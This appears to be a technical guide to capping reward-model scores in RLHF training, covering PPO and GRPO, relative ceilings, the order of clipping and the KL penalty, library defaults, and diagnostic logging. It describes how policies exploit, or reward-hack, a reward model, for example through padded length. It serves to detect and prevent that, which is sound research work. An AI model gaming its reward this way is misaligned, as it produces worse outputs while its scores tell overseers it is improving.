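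This experiment is only indirect evidence that a bound helps by steadying the critic. The cap limits a penalty, not a positive reward, and it changes which behaviour gets the highest total reward, so a steadier critic may not be the whole explanation. Removing the speed penalty worked even better: the Pendubot held its target for 6.87 seconds and the Franka for 14.58 seconds.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) test capped scores without training a policy. They use a reward model to steer a fixed language model's choice of words as it writes, so there is no critic. Capping the score at a bound B reduced exploitation in this setting too. They argue that a bound isn't enough on its own, because output quality also depends on how the reward varies between 0 and B.

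They also prove that if the reward model measures a user's preferences correctly, the best reward between 0 and B is a step function that gives 0 to every output below a threshold and B to every output above it. Each prompt has its own threshold, which equals the average value of the outputs that the best policy for this reward produces. Like a ceiling, the step function gives all the best outputs the same reward. But it also gives 0 to both mediocre and poor outputs, which widens the gap between mediocre and good ones and moves the policy further from the starting model. Since the proof assumes that the scores are correct, it doesn't show how to handle high scores that are wrong. The only safeguard is B itself, which limits the policy's KL divergence from the starting model to a constant multiple of B/β.

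### Gradual ceilings under GRPO

GRPO has no critic, so any benefit from bounding the reward can't come through the critic. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with GRPO and saw no exploitation, even with raw scores. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the reward model's scores fell too, whereas under exploitation the two diverge. Fu and colleagues suggest that training stayed stable because there was no critic.

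Under GRPO, PAR did only slightly better than raw scores late in training. Min-max scaling and standardisation gave almost the same results as raw scores, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling. Under PPO, the same model collapsed with raw scores but not with PAR. This suggests that the critic plays a large part in the collapse, although the two algorithms differ in other ways too.

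GRPO may also weaken PAR by dividing each group's advantages by the spread of its rewards. The table gives an example in which five outputs for a prompt have raw scores one point apart. It shows their GRPO advantages with raw scores and with PAR using a single reference. In one case the outputs score 0 to 4 points above the reference, and in the other they score 5 to 9 points above it.

| Output | Raw scores | PAR, leads of 0 to 4 | PAR, leads of 5 to 9 |
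|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | +1.41 | +0.97 | +0.81 |
| Second | +0.71 | +0.81 | +0.73 |
| Third | 0.00 | +0.40 | +0.49 |
| Fourth | −0.71 | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| Lowest | −1.41 | −1.74 | −1.88 |

With leads of 5 to 9 points, the PAR rewards span a range about 73 times narrower than with leads of 0 to 4, but the advantages are about as large. Raising the leads further changes the advantages little. Once all the leads are above about 5, adding a point to each shrinks every output's distance from the maximum reward by nearly the same factor, and dividing by the spread cancels that factor. This continues until the spread is so small that the constant in the denominator matters. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* uses the phrase "bounded returns, unbounded advantages" for a similar problem with small auxiliary rewards.

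PAR still compresses differences within the group, so the highest-scoring output gets less extra weight than it would with raw scores. But dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the overall push towards higher scores from fading. With a hard ceiling, the advantages are exactly zero when every output in a group reaches the ceiling. The division also cancels the extra restraint that PAR's small slope provides under PPO, since GRPO's KL penalty is a separate term in the loss and isn't divided.

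Two changes to GRPO could let the curve flatten as intended. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the group's mean reward, then multiplies by 6 instead of dividing by the spread. Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 then produce advantages a tenth as large as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, whereas dividing by the spread makes the two sets of advantages equal. In the paper's test, dropping the division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward, though a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

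The other option is to divide by the spread of rewards across the whole batch. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the advantages in a nearly tied group then stay small, in proportion to that group's own spread. But if most groups in the batch are nearly tied, the batch's spread also shrinks, and dividing by it magnifies small differences again. Fu and colleagues give a GRPO formula that divides by the group's spread, so the slight gain from PAR in their GRPO runs may understate how much a gradual ceiling can help without that division.

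## Choosing a ceiling and recognising saturation

The zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so the ceiling of 5.0 that Fu and colleagues used and the values that *ODIN* tried do not carry over to another reward model. Developers therefore need a reference point other than the raw scale for setting a ceiling, and the scores of ordinary outputs for the same prompt are the obvious candidate.

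### One ceiling on two prompts

A ceiling depends on absolute scores, but Bradley–Terry training fixes the scores for each prompt only up to a constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a score by itself therefore doesn't show whether a response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that applications that need a meaningful absolute value, such as safety gates, require a separate calibration step.

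Without a ceiling, the constant matters little, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and PPO's critic can learn to predict the constant.

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a recipe request have an average score of 6, and its equally good answers to a tax question have an average score of 1. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a global ceiling of 5 with a relative ceiling set at the 90th percentile of the reference scores for each prompt. The relative ceiling is 7.28 for the recipe request and 2.28 for the tax question.

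| | Recipe, ceiling 5 | Tax question, ceiling 5 | Either prompt, relative ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference outputs at the ceiling | 84% | 0.003% | 10% |
| Groups of eight that all tie | 25% | almost none | almost none |
| Reward lead of an exploit that scores 4 points above average | 0 | 4 | 1.28 |
| Largest KL divergence of the best policy, in nats | 0.17 | 10.4 | 2.3 |

With the global ceiling, responses to the recipe prompt reach the maximum score almost from the start, but an exploit on the tax question keeps its full score advantage over other responses. The last row uses the limit given earlier, log(1/P_ref(r ≥ c)).

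A relative ceiling can also be set a fixed number of points above the average reference score. This is easier to interpret because a given gap in Bradley–Terry scores means the same thing on every prompt. If the ceiling is 2 points above the average, the reward stops rising once the reward model gives an output an 88% chance of beating a typical reference output. Setting the ceiling at a percentile of the reference scores instead fixes how often the reference policy reaches it.

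The choice between a percentile ceiling and a fixed lead over the average matters most when the reference outputs for a prompt are nearly identical. If the standard deviation of their scores is only 0.1, the 90th percentile is 0.13 points above the average, and the policy can reach it with little improvement. A ceiling 2 points above the average leaves more room, but perhaps only exploits can score that high. Neither ceiling helps if the reference policy answers a prompt badly, because the best tenth of its answers may be bad too.

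A developer also needs enough samples to estimate a percentile accurately. Wang and colleagues used 64 samples per prompt. With that many, a ceiling set at the 58th-lowest score has between 5% and 19% of all reference outputs above it in 95% of cases. With only eight samples and the ceiling set at the highest score, that range is 0.3% to 37%.

### Finding where scores stop being reliable

The 90th percentile in the example is arbitrary. A better ceiling marks the point where higher scores no longer mean better outputs, which a developer can estimate before the main run:

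1. Sample outputs from the reference policy for each prompt, score them and store the scores. The reference policy and the reward model stay fixed, so one pass is enough.
2. Run a short pilot without a ceiling and save outputs throughout. Reference outputs rarely score as high as a trained policy's outputs, so they can't test the top of the scale.
3. Convert each pilot output's score into a lead over the average reference score for its prompt, and sort the leads into bands one point wide.
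4. Show an independent judge pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one from each of two neighbouring bands. Count how often the judge prefers the higher-scoring output.
5. Put the ceiling where that share falls to about 50%, and convert it into a percentile if desired.

Outputs from neighbouring bands differ by about 1 point on average, so if the reward model's scores fit people's choices, people should prefer the higher-scored output slightly over 70% of the time. About 40 comparisons per boundary are usually enough to distinguish that rate from chance, but a rate of 60% takes about 190.

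Fu and colleagues ran a similar check and found that the win rate dropped suddenly at a lead of about 1.4 points. A judge that shares the reward model's biases can miss such a drop, so some of the ratings should come from people. The check also needs repeating during training, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak grader's errors became more common as the policy learned to exploit them.

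### Constraining the average instead

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) also look for the score beyond which quality falls, which they call the proxy point. They then train the policy to reach that score and stay there.

They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the real next line, and a classifier checks whether the line has the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings. Neither reward came from a model trained on preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

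The team first trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. Both times the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at different reward values from the two proxy points found separately, and training towards this joint peak worked better.

Their best method, ξ-PPO, solves

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average rᵢ = θᵢ for each reward i,

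where θᵢ is the proxy point. Training gives each reward a weight, which increases while the average is below θᵢ and decreases when it is above. The weight can become negative, and the policy then gains by lowering its score.

ξ-PPO reached higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO, although the team allowed both methods ten preliminary runs. It also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% lower gave faster early progress but a lower plateau, and targets 10% higher led to over-optimisation. A further variant searched for the targets within a single run. It performed well, but Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of feasible targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. All the versions need some measurements of true quality.

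*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a language model as the reward model. The original code used a smooth curve to keep the weights between −1 and 1, but this left them high for too long after the policy had met its target. The re-implementation clips the weights instead.

The constraint differs from reward clipping mainly in that it limits the average score, whereas a clip limits every output's score. While the weight is positive, an output that scores 10 still gets a higher reward than one that scores 3. In the earlier example, ordinary answers score 1, good ones 3 and exploits 10. Of all policies with an average raw score of 2, the one closest to the reference policy produces exploits 6.4% of the time. If the average must instead be 2 after clipping at 3, the closest policy produces them only 0.5% of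 the time.

Unlike a clip, the constraint pushes the average back down after an overshoot and creates no ties, so high-scoring groups still provide a training signal. A developer could combine the constraint with a clip by constraining the average of clipped scores, though Moskovitz and colleagues didn't try this.

### The order of operations

Training code often clips, standardises and penalises the same score, and the order of these steps changes the result. If it clips first, the ceiling is in raw points, and standardising then stretches whatever spread remains. In the earlier group of eight, this gave the output that scored 4.9 an advantage of −2.65.

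If the code standardises rewards before clipping them, the ceiling is in standard deviations. In the same group, a limit of ±1 reduces the advantage of the output that scored 12.0 from +2.29 to +1 and leaves the others unchanged. That output still gets the largest reward, and it still inflates the mean and standard deviation used for the rest. The eight advantages now average −0.16 instead of 0, so the update tends to make the sampled outputs slightly less likely. If the code uses running statistics, the ceiling on the raw score also moves as they change.

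The code has to subtract each prompt's reference score before clipping. If it subtracts the score afterwards, every output in the group loses the same amount, so the group's advantages don't change.

The reward model's score should be clipped before the KL penalty is subtracted. Suppose the ceiling is 5 and β is 0.05, and an output that scores 12 has become a million times as likely as under the reference policy. Its penalty is about 0.69. Clipping first gives a total of 4.31. Subtracting first gives 11.31, which the clip reduces to 5, so the penalty has no effect. The penalty would lower the total only if it exceeded 7, when the output was about 10⁶¹ times as likely as under the reference policy. The higher an output's score, the larger the penalty would have to be, so the most inflated scores would be the least constrained. Methods that keep the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss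 avoid this problem.

### Defaults in training libraries

Current libraries differ in whether they clip rewards. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, for version 0.10.2, gives a default range of −10 to 10. In Hugging Face's TRL documentation, *RLOO Trainer* describes an optional clipping range that is unset by default, while *PPO Trainer*, which TRL classes as experimental, has no such setting. PyTorch's *RewardClipping* describes a general reinforcement learning tool with no default limits.

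| Library and method | Reward clipping | Normalisation | Default KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, all methods | −10 to 10 | Optional, by running mean and standard deviation | 0.01, in the reward or the loss |
| Hugging Face, RLOO | Optional, off | Optional for advantages, off | 0.05, in the reward |
| Hugging Face, PPO | No setting | Optional for rewards, off | 0.05, in the reward |

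The OpenRLHF guide says clipping comes before the advantage calculation, but not whether it comes before the optional normalisation. The RLOO page doesn't say whether clipping comes before the KL penalty. Users have to check the code for both.

OpenRLHF's default range of −10 to 10 may have no effect on exploitation. In the PPO runs by Fu and colleagues, exploitation began at an average score of about 6, so a ceiling of 10 would have done little to prevent it. The floor might matter more with other reward models. For example, a floor of −10 would give the same score to the three Wimbledon answers that Skywork V1 scored below −15, although two were right and one was wrong.

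Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets the KL coefficient to 0 by default because several recent studies of reasoning models, cited in its documentation, found the KL penalty unnecessary. If the reward model score is capped, no KL penalty then pulls the policy back towards the reference model once its outputs tie at the ceiling.

### What to log

Five measurements help to diagnose a capped run:

- the share of outputs at the ceiling, overall and for each prompt
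- the share of groups whose capped scores have no spread
- the average raw score beside the average capped score
- response length
- quality ratings from a judge independent of the reward model

TRL's RLOO and GRPO trainers log length, the spread of rewards and the share of outputs in groups with no spread, but not the share of outputs at the ceiling. Two of their metrics have misleading names here, since "clipped_ratio" measures outputs that hit the length limit and "clip_ratio" measures PPO-style clipping of probabilities. A custom reward function for the RLOO trainer can log its own metrics, so a developer who clips inside that function can record both the raw and clipped scores. This also ensures that clipping happens before the trainer processes the rewards.

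The PPO trainer logs the raw score, the KL term and the total separately. According to the documentation, the total should keep rising if training works as intended. This doesn't hold when the score has a ceiling, because the total levels off once most outputs reach it.

The share of groups with no spread becomes large only when most outputs are already at the ceiling. If each output independently has the same chance p of reaching the ceiling, all eight outputs in a group reach it with probability p⁸. That is 0.4% when half of all outputs are at the ceiling, 17% at 80% and 43% at 90%. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a page on training image generators and other diffusion models, treats a share persistently above about 0.5 as a sign of saturation or badly chosen task difficulty. Under the same assumption, about 92% of outputs would be at the ceiling when the share reaches 0.5. The page recommends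 watching the average spread within groups, which usually falls earlier.

Comparing the two shares can also show differences between prompts. If half of all outputs are at the ceiling but half of all groups are tied, some prompts must be fully saturated while others rarely reach the ceiling. A relative ceiling would help in that case.

When answers grow longer in a way that suggests padding, the reward model may not be the cause. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs in which answers grew longer while accuracy stayed flat. The answers grew because the loss averaged over tokens in a way that favoured long correct answers. Verma's remedy was to change the averaging and add a hard length limit. To tell the two causes apart, a developer can check whether longer answers to the same prompt get higher raw reward model scores.

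Independent ratings need a large enough sample. With 300 comparisons per checkpoint and no ties, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points for a win rate and about 4 for the difference between two checkpoints, so a drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

### Reading a plateau

Under a fixed ceiling, the reward goes flat whether training has succeeded or failed. Verma's book describes two failures that look alike on a plot of reward spread. It draws on runs with one or a few GPUs in which a program, such as a unit test, gave the reward, so its numbers may not apply to reward models.

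In entropy collapse, the outputs in a group become identical, and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05. In advantage collapse, the outputs in each group all pass or all fail, so the spread of rewards within each group drops to zero while the average reward is still above zero. Verma reports that warning signs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down.

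Saturation at a ceiling is a form of advantage collapse in which the average capped score equals the ceiling. If the spread of scores is zero but the average is below the ceiling, the ceiling isn't the cause, and the developer should check for identical outputs. For advantage collapse, Verma recommends using groups of at least 16, removing prompts that are too easy or too hard, and favouring groups with mixed results when sampling. Favouring mixed groups is riskier with a capped reward model score, because the scores in a mixed group may differ by only a few hundredths of a point just below the ceiling.

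Verma also describes reward hacking in which the reward stays flat or rises while the KL divergence rises and a separate judge's ratings fall. A capped run can therefore get worse while its reward stays flat, and only outside ratings show it. The table gives a response to each pattern, based on the mechanisms and experiments described so far. No team has tested the responses against each other.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Response |
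|---|---|---|
| Most outputs at the ceiling, ratings high and steady | Success | Stop |
| Most outputs at the ceiling, ratings too low, judge agrees with the order of raw scores above it | Ceiling too low | Raise the ceiling to where agreement ends |
| Most outputs at the ceiling, ratings too low, agreement above it near 50% | Reward model can't rank strong answers | Retrain the reward model on comparisons between strong answers |
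| Most outputs at the ceiling, ratings falling, length or another habit increasing | Exploits reach the ceiling | Stop, return to the best-rated checkpoint and retrain the reward model on these outputs |
| Few outputs at the ceiling, raw scores rising, ratings falling | Exploitation below the ceiling | Stop and retrain the reward model, or penalise the habit directly |
| Some prompts saturated, others never at the ceiling | Different score offsets | Switch to a relative ceiling, which raises it on the saturated prompts |
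| No spread, average below the ceiling, outputs nearly identical | Entropy collapse | Stop and resume from an earlier checkpoint with more exploration, leaving the ceiling alone |

Raising the ceiling is the riskiest of these responses because it restores the extra reward for outputs that score just above the old ceiling. As in the three-output example, even a slightly higher ceiling can let exploits dominate. Any increase should therefore be followed soon by a new round of ratings, starting with the outputs that score above the old ceiling.
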